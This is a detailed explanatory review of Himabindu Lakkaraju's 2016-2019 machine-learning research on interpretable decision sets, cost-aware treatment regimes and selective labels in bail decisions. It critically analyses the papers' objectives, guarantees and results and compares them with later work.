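# Himabindu Lakkaraju's research from 2016 to 2019: readable rules, bail decisions and explanations of black-box models

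## Background and interpretable decision sets (2016)

Himabindu Lakkaraju is a computer scientist at Harvard University. She studies machine learning for decisions that seriously affect people, such as whether a judge releases a defendant before trial, which treatment a doctor prescribes, and which pupils a school selects for help.

According to *Hima Lakkaraju CV*, Lakkaraju did her doctorate at Stanford from September 2012 to September 2018, with Jure Leskovec as her adviser, and was a research intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond from June to September 2016. Her thesis committee included Jon Kleinberg, Eric Horvitz and Cynthia Rudin, who all wrote papers with her in these years. In *AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making*, she traces her interest in judges' decisions to the first years of her PhD and a discussion of how human judgment goes wrong in criminal justice. Her 2018 dissertation,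 *Human-centric machine learning*, deals with the same kind of decision in law, healthcare and public policy.

Lakkaraju went to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2018. According to a later CV, she became an assistant professor in January 2020, with a position shared between the Business School and the computer science department. She leads the AI4LIFE research group there, and on her homepage she describes a wider agenda that now includes large language models. Her papers from 2016 to 2019 use simpler data, mostly tables with one row per person.

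Lakkaraju's research from 2016 to 2019 addresses the problem of black-box models, predictive models whose outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or follow. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, too many for a person to read at once. Researchers can explain such a model after training it, or they can build a model that people can read from the start. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, takes the second approach.

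They worked with three datasets. The first, which several later papers also use, covers 86,152 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. It records each defendant's age, gender, current charge and past offences, and one of four outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new non-violent crime, a new violent crime, or none of these. The other two contain the school records of 21,713 students, some of whom dropped out or graduated late, and the medical records of 150,743 patients with one of six diseases.

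### Patterns, lists and sets

Each rule is built from a pattern, a conjunction of conditions on features, such as "Age ≥ 50 and Smoker = Yes". There are too many possible patterns to try them all, so Lakkaraju and colleagues first ran Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding the frequent ones. Apriori starts with single conditions, drops those that hold for too few cases, joins the rest into pairs, drops the rare pairs, and so on to longer patterns. This misses no frequent patterns, because a longer pattern never holds for more cases than any of its parts does. The threshold was 1% of the dataset, or about 860 people in the bail data, and no rarer pattern could become a rule. Pairing each remaining pattern with each class label gives the candidate rules.

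The usual way to arrange such rules was a decision list, a chain of if-then-else rules in which each rule applies only if no earlier one did. In a list learned from the medical data, patients who have a respiratory illness, smoke and are at least 50 are labeled as having lung cancer. Of the remaining patients, those at risk of depression are labeled as having depression. Of those still left, patients aged 60 or over with a body-mass index of at least 0.2 (evidently on a rescaled range) are labeled as having diabetes.

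The diabetes rule states two conditions, a body-mass index of at least 0.2 and an age of 60 or over, but it also applies only to people who are not at risk of depression and are not smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. A careful reader might notice that anyone over 60 is also over 50, so the second exclusion covers all smokers with a respiratory illness. Few people will work this out in their heads, and it gets harder with every step down the list. Classes that appear only near the bottom are the hardest to understand, because they are defined mainly by what they are not.

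A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, each meant to be read alone. Any rule list or decision tree can be rewritten as a decision set, so a set can express anything they can. (Lakkaraju later returned to lists for assigning treatments, and used two-level decision sets to explain black-box models.) But dropping the order creates two problems. Some cases satisfy no rule, and these get a default label, the most common class in the training data. Others satisfy several rules. The published medical set contains one rule that predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another that predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over with a body-mass index of at least 0.2. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness can easily satisfy both. The model then uses the rule with the better F1 score in training, a measure that combines precision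 (how often the rule is right when it applies) with recall (how much of the class it catches). Across the three datasets, the default label or the tie-break decided 14% to 22% of cases, and in those cases reading one rule alone does not give the prediction.

### The objective and its guarantee

Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore penalised overlap while learning the rules, which by their account no earlier method had done. They scored each possible rule set on seven terms. In the table, M is the number of patterns, N the number of data points and L the maximum rule length. The values in the last two columns were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas, assuming equal weights, 1,000 data points, 100 patterns, two classes and a maximum rule length of 3.

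| Term | Formula | Score of the empty rule set | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rules | M − number of rules | 100 | 100 |
| Short rules | L·M − total number of conditions | 300 | 300 |
| Little overlap within a class | N·M² − cases shared by rules of the same class | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Little overlap between classes | N·M² − cases shared by rules of different classes | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
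| Class coverage | number of classes with at least one rule | 0 | 2 |
| Precision | N·M − cases that rules cover wrongly | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Recall | cases that at least one rule covers correctly | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sum | | 20,100,400 | 20,101,402 |

The class-coverage term helps keep rare diseases in the rule set, which a method that optimized only for brevity would leave out. The objective is a weighted sum of all the terms.

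Finding the best rule set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of candidate rules grows. But the sum is submodular, meaning that adding a rule helps less the more rules the set already holds, and approximate methods with guarantees exist for such functions. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose one called smooth local search. It keeps a working set of rules, empty at first, and repeatedly draws random rule sets that include each rule in the working set with probability 2/3 and each other candidate with probability 1/3. From these draws it estimates how much each candidate raises or lowers the score on average. It adds a candidate to the working set if the gain exceeds a threshold, removes one if the loss exceeds the threshold, and estimates again after every change. When nothing more changes, it outputs one last random set drawn the same way. A second run outputs the rules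 *outside* the working set instead, and the method keeps the better of the two results. The expected score of that result is at least 2/5 of the best possible, minus a term that shrinks to zero as the problem grows.

That guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because five of the seven terms are a constant minus some quantity. In the worked example, the empty rule set, which gives everyone the default label, scores 99.995% of the highest possible score. Any 100 of the 200 candidate rules would score at least 74%. The constants do not change which rule set is best, but they make nearly every rule set count as close to the best.

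They also affect the search. The threshold for adding a rule is 2/K² of the estimated best score, where K is the number of candidate rules. Here that is roughly 750 to 1,000 points, while covering every case correctly is worth 1,000 points in total. Almost no rule would pass, so the procedure would return a random third of the candidates.

The guarantee is therefore useful only when the weights offset the constants. Rescaling each term to run from 0 to 1 is not enough, since the empty set would still score five of the seven possible points. After rescaling, class coverage and recall must together have more than one and a half times the combined weight of the other five terms before the guarantee rules out the empty set. Filip and Kliegr (2019), who reimplemented the method in *PyIDS*, made the related complaint that the terms' scales differ so much that users can infer little from a weight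 about the rules it will produce.

In practice, Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights by adjusting one at a time, looking for the highest AUC on 5% of the data that they had held back. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.) They accepted only weights that produced rule sets with no more than 15 rules, an average length of at most 10, overlap of at most 0.10, at most 15% of cases uncovered, and a rule for every class. This tuning contributed more to the quality of the published rule sets than the theorem did.

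### Accuracy and readability

The comparison included three other rule learners. Bayesian decision lists aim for short lists, CBA builds lists from frequent patterns with accuracy in mind, and CN2 is a classic method from 1989. The AUC scores, from ten-fold cross-validation, were these, with the best method on the bail data first:

| Method | Bail | Student | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (50 trees) | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
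| CN2 | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Random forest (50 trees) | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| CBA | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| Decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

Decision sets ranked sixth of eight methods on every dataset. They trailed the random forest by about one point on the bail data, two on the student data and nearly three on the medical data. Based on significance tests, Lakkaraju and colleagues call the bail and student results comparable to those of CBA, CN2 and decision trees, and they concede a slight loss on the medical data. That seems fair, but in their abstract they go further and say the method is on par with the state of the art. Even the best method scored no higher than 65 on the medical data.

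What the lost points bought was brevity. On the medical data:

| Method | Rules | Average rule length | Share of classes with a rule | Share uncovered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable decision sets | 12 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 11 | 8.46 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| CBA | 32 | 8.60 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CN2 | 38 | 9.78 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

In the length column, Lakkaraju and colleagues count the conditions of each rule in a list plus those of every rule above it. The medical list described earlier has 1.7 conditions per rule as printed and 6.7 by this count, while the matching decision set has 2.6. The choice is defensible because a reader does have to take in the earlier rules, but the lists are long only by this count. The experimenters capped CN2's rules at ten conditions, so its average of 9.78 mostly reflects the cap. The decision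 set had to meet the limits used in tuning, so its good values for overlap, coverage and classes partly reflect those limits.

Under the printed formula, the overlap figure of 0.09 is an average per pair of rules. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so the average patient would have about six overlaps. That is hard to reconcile with the default label and tie-break together deciding at most 22% of cases.

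Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested the objective by removing parts of it. Removing the precision term lowered AUC on the medical data from 61.19 to 51.26, close to guessing, and removing the recall term lowered it to 53.38. Without the class-coverage term, the model lost its rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. Removing the two terms for brevity raised AUC to 63.64, almost the random forest's score, but lengthened the average rule from 3.17 conditions to 6.88. Most of the accuracy gap with the random forest on this dataset therefore came from keeping the rules short.

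### The user study

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether people understand the rules, which few developers of rule learners had done. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list, both learned from the medical data, and answered twelve questions. Ten were true-or-false questions, such as whether the model is certain to predict lung cancer for a patient who smokes and has a respiratory illness. The answer is no, because the patient's age is not given. The other two asked for a written description of all patients with a given disease. Two graders marked the descriptions, agreed on 89% of them, and excluded the rest.

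With the decision set, 81% of the descriptions were correct, against 17% with the list. On the true-or-false questions, students scored 97% with the set and 82% with the list, and took an average of 28 and 36 seconds respectively. As expected, the typical mistake with lists was to describe a rule without saying that it applies only when none of the rules above it do.

A gap of 64 points is large, even in a small study. The figures for effort are weaker evidence. Correct descriptions took an average of 113 seconds and 31 words with the set, against 397 seconds and 121 words with the list. These averages exclude incorrect answers, so if about half the students had the list, its averages rest on roughly eight descriptions. A correct description of a list also has to spell out the negations, so it was bound to be long.

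The study used one dataset and one rival method, and its participants were students who already knew about logical conjunctions and if-then-else structures. Judges and doctors might do worse with both formats, or their results might differ less between the two. The study also compared rules produced by two learning methods, rather than the same rules in two layouts, and the Bayesian list had no rule for two of the six diseases. Participants did not have to make decisions with the rules, so the study does not show whether understanding a model's rules leads to better decisions.

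### Later tests of the method

Researchers still compare new methods with interpretable decision sets; *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) includes them among its rule-based baselines. Those who have tried to run the method on other data have had more difficulty than the 2016 paper suggests.

The first difficulty was speed. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported learning from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes. Filip and Kliegr found the released code slow and wrote a version that stores each rule's coverage and overlaps instead of recomputing them. On the iris data, a textbook set of 150 flowers, their version was up to several orders of magnitude faster and trained on 35 candidate rules in about four seconds. But neither version could handle public datasets as large as the original ones. Filip and Kliegr could not explain the discrepancy, and they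 could not rerun the 2016 experiments because the original datasets are not public. They also found that repeated runs of smooth local search can return quite different rule sets, as expected from a procedure that ends with a random draw.

Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, had similar trouble with the method. They tried it on five public datasets and got no result on the two largest, of 7,195 and 16,348 records. On two of the other three, its AUC was no better than guessing, which they attributed to the difficulty of tuning the weights. Their own method also rewards rules that cover different cases, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidate rules, while for decision sets it grows with the square of that number. Zhang and Gionis were promoting a rival method, and a better-tuned decision set might have done better, but their difficulty is still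 some evidence that the weights are hard to tune.

They also point out that 2/5 is no longer the best guarantee for an objective of this kind, since a randomised algorithm from 2015 reaches 1/2. Their own method achieves the same factor for a different objective. The better fraction does not help with the constants, because the empty set meets a guarantee of 1/2 as easily as one of 2/5. Other researchers have used integer programming to look for optimal rule sets directly, but this becomes intractable on large datasets, according to *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026).

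Antony and colleagues ran the most extensive of these tests, on twelve datasets. Decision sets reached a mean accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the better of their two new methods. But the rules covered only 35% of the test cases on average, compared with 97% for that method. On the Adult census data they covered 6%, and accuracy was still 0.81, so the default label must have made nearly all the predictions. Such a model can be short and accurate but explain almost nothing. It is unclear how much of this is the method's fault. The 2016 experiments discarded any weights that left more than 15% of cases uncovered, whereas Antony and colleagues drew weights between 1 and 500 and mention no such limit. They also took their candidate rules from boosted trees instead of Apriori. The objective seems to permit low coverage, so users have to guard against it separately.

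In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) examined more exactly whether each rule can be read alone. They proved that a rule's conditions guarantee its prediction if no rule with a different label can apply to the same case. When rules can conflict in this way, finding a correct explanation can be computationally hard, and a person cannot simply read it off the rules. They also checked rule sets from two widely used tools. Among pairs of rules with different labels, about 50% could conflict in the sets from Orange and 99% in those from Boomer, which combines overlapping rules on purpose to gain accuracy.

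Siala and colleagues did not test interpretable decision sets, whose objective discourages such conflicts. But they count two rules as overlapping if any possible case could satisfy both, while Lakkaraju and colleagues count only cases in the training data. Two rules can therefore have no overlap by the 2016 measure and still give contradictory labels to a new patient.

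## Cost-effective treatment regimes, with Cynthia Rudin

Decision sets predict what will happen to a person, but doctors and judges also have to choose what to do. Their records show only what happened after the choice they made. A doctor may also need to order an expensive or unpleasant test before choosing well. Lakkaraju and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, addressed both problems in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes* (2017). They had posted a preprint with the same results table, *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, in October 2016.

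A treatment regime is a rule that assigns each person a treatment based on their characteristics. Lakkaraju and Rudin wrote their regimes as decision lists, whose rules are applied in order. In the 2016 work, that order made the rules harder to read, but here it can reduce testing, because a patient whose treatment is determined by the second rule doesn't need the tests in the fifth.

### What the objective counts

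The method looks for the list with the highest value of

λ₁ × expected outcome − λ₂ × average assessment cost − λ₃ × average treatment cost

The weights λ are non-negative and set how much outcome is worth giving up to save a unit of cost. Treatment cost is the cost of whatever the list assigns. Assessment cost covers every characteristic that someone has to measure before a rule applies. In the asthma regime that Lakkaraju and Rudin published, the treatments are quick-relief drugs and the more intensive controller drugs, and assessment costs build up as follows:

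| Rule | Treatment | New measurements and their costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive spirometry, previous asthma, severe cough | Controller | Spirometry 4, asthma history 1, cough 1 | 6 |
| Positive spirometry, no previous asthma | Quick relief | None | 6 |
| Short of breath, female, 40 or over, previous asthma | Controller | Breath 1, gender 1, age 1 | 9 |
| Positive peak flow, no previous respiratory problem, wheezing | Quick relief | Peak flow 2, respiratory history 1, wheezing 1 | 13 |
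| Chest pain, previous respiratory problem, positive methacholine | Controller | Chest pain 1, methacholine 6 | 20 |
| Everyone else | Quick relief | None | 20 |

The published costs do not include respiratory history, so the table gives it a cost of 1, like the other questions about a patient's past. The methacholine test, the most expensive, comes last, and by Lakkaraju and Rudin's count only 8.23% of patients take it.

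The last row departs from the preprint's formula, which adds up costs only for people who get their treatment from a numbered rule. Under that formula, patients who reach the final "else" would cost nothing, although they have had every test on the list. During the search, the cost of each new rule is added for everyone still without a treatment, but the printed formula for this step mistakenly counts a test again whenever a later rule reuses it. It would count spirometry twice for a patient treated under the second rule. The search records which characteristics each person has needed, so the program may well have avoided this double counting.

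Lakkaraju and Rudin overstated the gap when they wrote that earlier methods did not explicitly account for the cost of gathering information. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, by Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), had already pointed out that a decision list reduces the number of tests needed. Among lists with equally good estimated outcomes, their algorithm picks the one with the lowest measurement cost, and their formula counts the cost of testing people who reach the final "else". But they used cost only to break ties, and for simplicity they gave every measurement the same cost. Lakkaraju and Rudin's objective allows a slightly worse outcome to avoid an expensive test, and it also includes the cost of the treatment.

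### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

The expected outcome is the hardest term to compute. A patient who took quick-relief drugs might have done better on controller drugs, but the records cannot show it. Lakkaraju and Rudin used doubly robust estimation, an existing technique that combines two models. The first predicts the outcome ŷ(x, a) of a person with characteristics x under treatment a. The second estimates ω̂(x, a), the probability that such a person received treatment a in the records. They fitted a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the treatment. If person i received treatment aᵢ and had outcome yᵢ, the estimated outcome under treatment a is

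o(i, a) = ŷ(xᵢ, a) + [1(aᵢ = a) / ω̂(xᵢ, a)] × (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ, a))

Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the person received treatment a and 0 otherwise. The regime's expected outcome is the average of o over everyone, where a is the treatment the regime would assign to each person.

Suppose four similar patients would each score 80 on controller drugs, but the outcome model predicts only 70. One of them received the drugs, and the treatment model correctly gives each patient a 1/4 probability of receiving them. The estimate stays at 70 for the other three patients and becomes 70 + 10 ÷ 1/4, or 110, for the treated one. The average is 80, the correct score, despite the outcome model's error. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right and the treatment model is wrong. Real outcomes then differ from the predictions only by chance, and these differences average out to zero whatever the weights. The estimate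 is therefore unbiased if either model is right.

This protection disappears if unobservables, facts missing from the data, influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave controller drugs to patients who looked sicker than their records suggest, the drugs will seem less effective than they are, and neither model can correct for it. The preprint omits the condition that there are no such unobservables, and the published version adds it. Both of Lakkaraju and Rudin's datasets are observational, and Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can test whether the condition holds in such data, whereas a randomised trial meets it automatically.

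Both models may well be wrong, particularly when the outcome model is a linear regression on a score with four levels. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) cautioned that combining two wrong models may be no better than relying on one. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) calls the problem "double fragility", in which the two models' errors can compound in the correction term and make the result more biased than a simpler estimate.

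### Building the list

Finding the best list is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues had used a greedy method that finds the best one-rule list, then the best second rule to add, and so on, with at most two variables per rule. The rule that looks best on its own may not be the first rule in the best complete list.

Lakkaraju and Rudin instead treated building the list as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice leads to a new state and earns a reward. The state records which characteristics have been needed for each person so far and which treatment, if any, they have been given. The list starts empty, and each choice either adds a rule, made of a frequent pattern and a treatment, or completes the list by assigning a default treatment to everyone left. The reward is the estimated outcome of the people newly assigned a treatment, minus the new costs, with a separate weight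 on each term.

Lakkaraju and Rudin explored these choices with 50,000 iterations of UCT, a tree search that uses upper confidence bounds. Each node is a partial list. At each node the algorithm favours rules that have led to good results, but it adds a bonus for rules it has seldom tried, so that one unlucky attempt does not rule out a good option.

They also used an optimistic bound to prune partial lists that were not worth extending. The bound assumes that everyone still without a treatment will get the best one for them, at no cost and without further tests. Suppose a partial list scores 30 points and the remaining people could add at most 40. If the search has already found a complete list worth 75, it abandons that branch, because no list that begins this way can score more than 70. It also abandons a branch if stopping at once with the best default treatment would be worth more than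 the bound.

This pruning never discards the best list. But the bound is loose because it adds up the most favourable estimate for each person, and single estimates can be far too high, like the 110 above. The search also stops after a fixed number of iterations, so there is no proof that its final list is the best.

### Results on bail and asthma

The bail data cover the same 86,152 released defendants as the 2016 work. The two "treatments" are release on personal recognizance, a promise to return (cost 20), and release on conditions or bond (cost 40). Outcomes score 100 for no misconduct, 66 for failure to appear, 33 for a non-violent crime and 0 for a violent crime. The second dataset covers 60,048 asthma patients. Quick-relief drugs cost 10 and controller drugs 15, and outcomes score from 0 for an attack within two weeks to 100 for at least four months without one.

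Lakkaraju and Rudin compared their regimes with three earlier methods, using ten-fold cross-validation. In the table, "assess" and "treat" are average costs per person.

| Regime | Bail: outcome | Assess | Treat | Asthma: outcome | Assess | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 79.2 | 8.88 | 31.09 | 74.38 | 13.87 | 11.81 |
| Without treatment cost | 80.5 | 8.93 | 34.48 | 77.39 | 14.02 | 12.87 |
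| Without assessment cost | 81.3 | 13.83 | 32.02 | 78.32 | 18.28 | 12.02 |
| Outcome only | 81.7 | 13.98 | 34.49 | 79.37 | 18.28 | 12.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 77.6 | 14.53 | 35.23 | 71.88 | 18.58 | 11.83 |
| Modified covariate approach | 73.4 | 19.03 | 35.48 | 70.32 | 19.53 | 12.01 |
| Outcome weighted learning | 72.9 | 28 | 35.18 | 71.02 | 25 | 12.38 |
| Human decisions | 69.37 | – | 33.39 | 68.32 | – | 12.28 |

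On the bail data, counting costs lowered the outcome score by 2.5 points but cut assessment cost by more than a third. On the asthma data, the score fell by 5 points and assessment cost by about a quarter. The treatment costs imply that the full regime put conditions on about 55% of defendants, while judges put them on 67%.

The outcome-only regimes cost about as much to assess as the lists of Zhang and colleagues but score 4.1 and 7.5 points higher. This suggests that the less greedy search and the longer rules helped, independently of any attempt to reduce cost.

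The cost figures are inconsistent. According to the preprint, Lakkaraju and Rudin chose the weights using held-out data and required an average assessment cost of at most 4. But the table lists costs of 8.88 and 13.87, and checking just the first rule of the asthma list costs 6.

The printed lists do not match the average costs either. If 8.23% of asthma patients have a cost of 20 and the rest have at most 13, the average cannot exceed 13.6. The bail list asks about a defendant's personal life only near the end, and 21.23% of defendants get these questions. Their cost is at most 11 and everyone else's is at most 5, so the average is at most 6.3, well below 8.88. Perhaps the cross-validation runs produced different lists, or the percentages leave out people who matched no rule and received the default. The large differences between methods probably hold, but the exact savings are uncertain.

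### Did the regimes beat judges and doctors?

In the preprint, Lakkaraju and Rudin say that the learned regimes "perform better than human experts". The gap is nearly 10 points on the bail data and 6 on the asthma data. But the human score is an average of real outcomes, while the regimes' scores are partly predictions. When a regime chose the treatment the person had actually received, Lakkaraju and Rudin used the recorded outcome. Otherwise, they used the prediction of the outcome model ŷ. This method is simpler than the doubly robust estimate, but it has no second model to compensate for errors in ŷ.

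The learning objective and the evaluation use the same outcome model. If that model overrates a treatment for some group, the search will tend to assign the treatment to that group, and the evaluation will then count the model's error as a success. The correction term in the objective reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. All the rival methods also beat the human decisions, including a linear version of outcome weighted learning, which scored 71.3 and 71.02. This could be because all of these algorithms are better than judges and doctors, or because the evaluation overrates any algorithm.

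Lakkaraju and Rudin also chose the costs and scores themselves, with advice from subject experts on the bail data. A judge who cares mainly about preventing violent crime may accept more missed court dates, and would score lower for that deliberate choice. The data also contain no detained defendants, so neither the regime nor the comparison covers the decision whether to release someone at all. Lakkaraju's work on selective labels deals with that decision and with factors missing from the data. The 2017 results are reasonable evidence that the method finds lower-cost lists than its rivals, but weak evidence that using them would improve on human decisions.

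### Later interpretable regimes

Much of the later work has tried to find regimes that are provably the best of their kind. In *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*, Jo, Aghaei and Vayanos (2021) used mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for problems with yes-or-no choices. They proved that, under mild conditions, their trees approach the best possible regime as the number of records grows.

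Rudin later worked on the same problem with other colleagues. In *Fast optimization of weighted sparse decision trees* (2022), Behrouz, Lécuyer and colleagues, including Rudin, wrote that no earlier method for learning regimes as lists or trees had fully optimised them, because the techniques did not yet exist. Fast solvers for optimal trees existed by 2022, but they could not weight people differently, which is necessary to correct for who received which treatment. The team rounded the weights to small whole numbers and copied each person's record that many times, which was up to a hundred times faster than using the weights directly and lost little accuracy. Rudin also returned to unordered rules. According to *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), she and Wang used rule sets in 2022 to assign treatments for outcomes with only two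 values. In *Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2023), Parikh, Lanners and colleagues, again including Rudin, learned regimes for people with seizures in intensive care by comparing similar patients.

In *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025) find exactly optimal trees nearly 50 times faster than the popular policytree package. They use doubly robust scores and a bound much like the one from 2017, which assumes that people not yet assigned a treatment get their best possible result. Their simulations had at most 2,000 people and trees two or three levels deep, so the regimes guaranteed to be optimal were very short.

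Fewer researchers have studied the cost of tests. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) describes a method that accounts for it, including discounts for tests done together, but the method is for classification. Its trees had significantly lower costs than those of an earlier method in 21 of 45 scenarios, and higher costs in one. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Balancing utility and cost in dynamic treatment regimes*, still call assessment costs "relatively underexplored". In their method, the doctor decides before each of two treatments which further tests are worth ordering, given the patient's results so far. Learning such a regime requires past records in which every patient had every test.

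Regimes that differ greatly from current practice are still hard to evaluate, because past records hold few cases that match them. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes a cautious approach. It uses a readable tree to model what clinicians already do, then builds the new regime from common treatment patterns. The records then contain enough similar cases to evaluate the regime, but it cannot depart far from current practice.

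*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, by Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (July 2026), reported a test in live use. They estimate the outcome of each possible action with a doubly robust method, then search for the best readable tree that follows a company's business rules. A major airline used the trees for 17 weeks to price premium seats, and revenue from these upgrades rose by 6.9% per booking. The trial was not randomised, so Drissi and colleagues compared the results with a combination of untreated cases, weighted to match the earlier trend. Like Lakkaraju and Rudin, they had to assume that no unobserved factor affected both the past decisions and the outcomes. This assumption is easier to accept for prices, which companies often set by explicit rules from recorded data, than for the decisions of judges and doctors, who meet people in person and may respond to things that are not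 recorded.

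## Selective labels and the study of bail decisions

The bail data in Lakkaraju's earlier papers left out everyone whom a judge had jailed, so the data could not show whether judges had released the right people. Adding the jailed defendants would not have been enough to answer that question. If an algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, researchers can check court records to see whether that person came back to court. They cannot do this for someone whom the algorithm would release but the judge jailed, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

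Such data have selective labels because the outcome is recorded only if a human decided a certain way. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

Filling each gap with the outcomes of similar people who were released can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and the judge releases 70, of whom 7 fail to appear. At that rate, 3 of the 30 jailed defendants would also have failed to appear. But the judge met these people and may have jailed the ones who seemed most likely to run, in which case the true number could be 9. An algorithm that releases all 30 would then get credit for 6 court appearances that would never have happened. Doubly robust estimation cannot correct for the judge's impressions either, because they are unobservables.

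### Contraction

Lakkaraju's answer came in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which she wrote with the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Jure Leskovec and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. It has four steps:

1. Find the judge with the highest leniency, meaning the one who releases the largest share of defendants, and take all of that judge's cases.
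2. Use the algorithm to rank the defendants whom this judge released, from riskiest to safest.
3. Detain people from the top of the ranking until the share released equals that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the failures among those still released, as a share of all the lenient judge's defendants, and compare this with the stricter judge's failure rate.

The algorithm only ever detains people who were in fact released, so every outcome in the count is on record.

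In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 20 of them fail to appear. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 fail to appear. The algorithm detains the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If 8 of those 10 were among the 20 who failed to appear, 12 failures remain. The algorithm then releases 80 people, as the stricter judge did, but with 12 failures instead of 15.

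The comparison is fair to the stricter judge even if that judge noticed things that are not in the data, because the 15 already reflects whatever the judge gained from a defendant's manner in court.

The comparison depends on both judges seeing similar defendants, so the method needs courts to assign cases more or less at random. Suppose the stricter judge worked on days with more serious cases, where the lenient judge's approach would have produced 25 failures instead of 20. The stricter judge then prevented 10 failures by jailing 10 more people, leaving 15, while the algorithm prevented only 8, leaving 12. Comparing 12 with 15 would wrongly suggest that the algorithm did better.

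Contraction also leaves the lenient judge's 10 detentions in place, although the algorithm might have released some of those people. Suppose it rates 4 of them as low-risk. On its own, it would release those 4 and detain 4 more of the people whom the judge released. The records show how many of the 4 released by the judge failed. If 2 did, the algorithm's total falls from 12 to 10, plus however many of the 4 detained by the judge would have failed, which nobody knows. The true total is between 10 and 14, still better than the judge's 15. With more disagreement, the range would soon include 15. So the method works best when the algorithm would also detain most of the people whom the lenient judge detained. It exactly measures a joint policy in which the lenient judge decides first and the algorithm may only add detentions.

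Contraction relies on the most lenient judge, which limits it in two ways. It cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release 95% of defendants if no judge releases more than 90%. Its estimate is also less precise when that judge has handled fewer cases. With 100 cases each, a difference of 3 failures could easily be due to chance.

Lakkaraju and her co-authors applied contraction to real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and concluded that it was useful for comparing human decision-makers with predictive models in all three. Real data can show that the method is usable, but they cannot confirm its estimates of what an algorithm would do on its own, because the missing outcomes remain unknown. Confirming those estimates requires simulated data, where the experimenter knows how everyone would have behaved.

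### Judges in New York City

The same five researchers carried out a much larger study of bail, with Kleinberg as first author. They released it as a working paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2018. They chose bail because judges are legally supposed to base the decision on little more than a prediction, without considering guilt or punishment. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. For the New York data, the paper uses "crime" to mean failure to appear unless otherwise stated.

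The city's records for November 2008 to November 2013 contained 1,460,462 cases. In many of them no judge had to decide on release, for example because the police had issued a ticket or the case ended at the first hearing. Excluding these cases left 758,027 defendants. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 cases to use only in the final draft and trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 80% of the rest. These black-box models add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, with no other demographic information. The results below come from cases not used in training.

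Judges released many defendants whose predicted risk was very high. The model predicted an average 62.6% chance of failing to appear for the riskiest 1% of defendants, and judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, a little below the prediction but nearly four times the usual rate. Police arrested 62.7% of this group for a new crime, and 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery.

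This does not yet prove that the judges predicted badly, because they might have known these defendants were risky and released them anyway, thinking jail was justified only in extreme cases. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by comparing lenient with strict judges. If a strict judge ranks defendants accurately by risk, the additional people he or she jails should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

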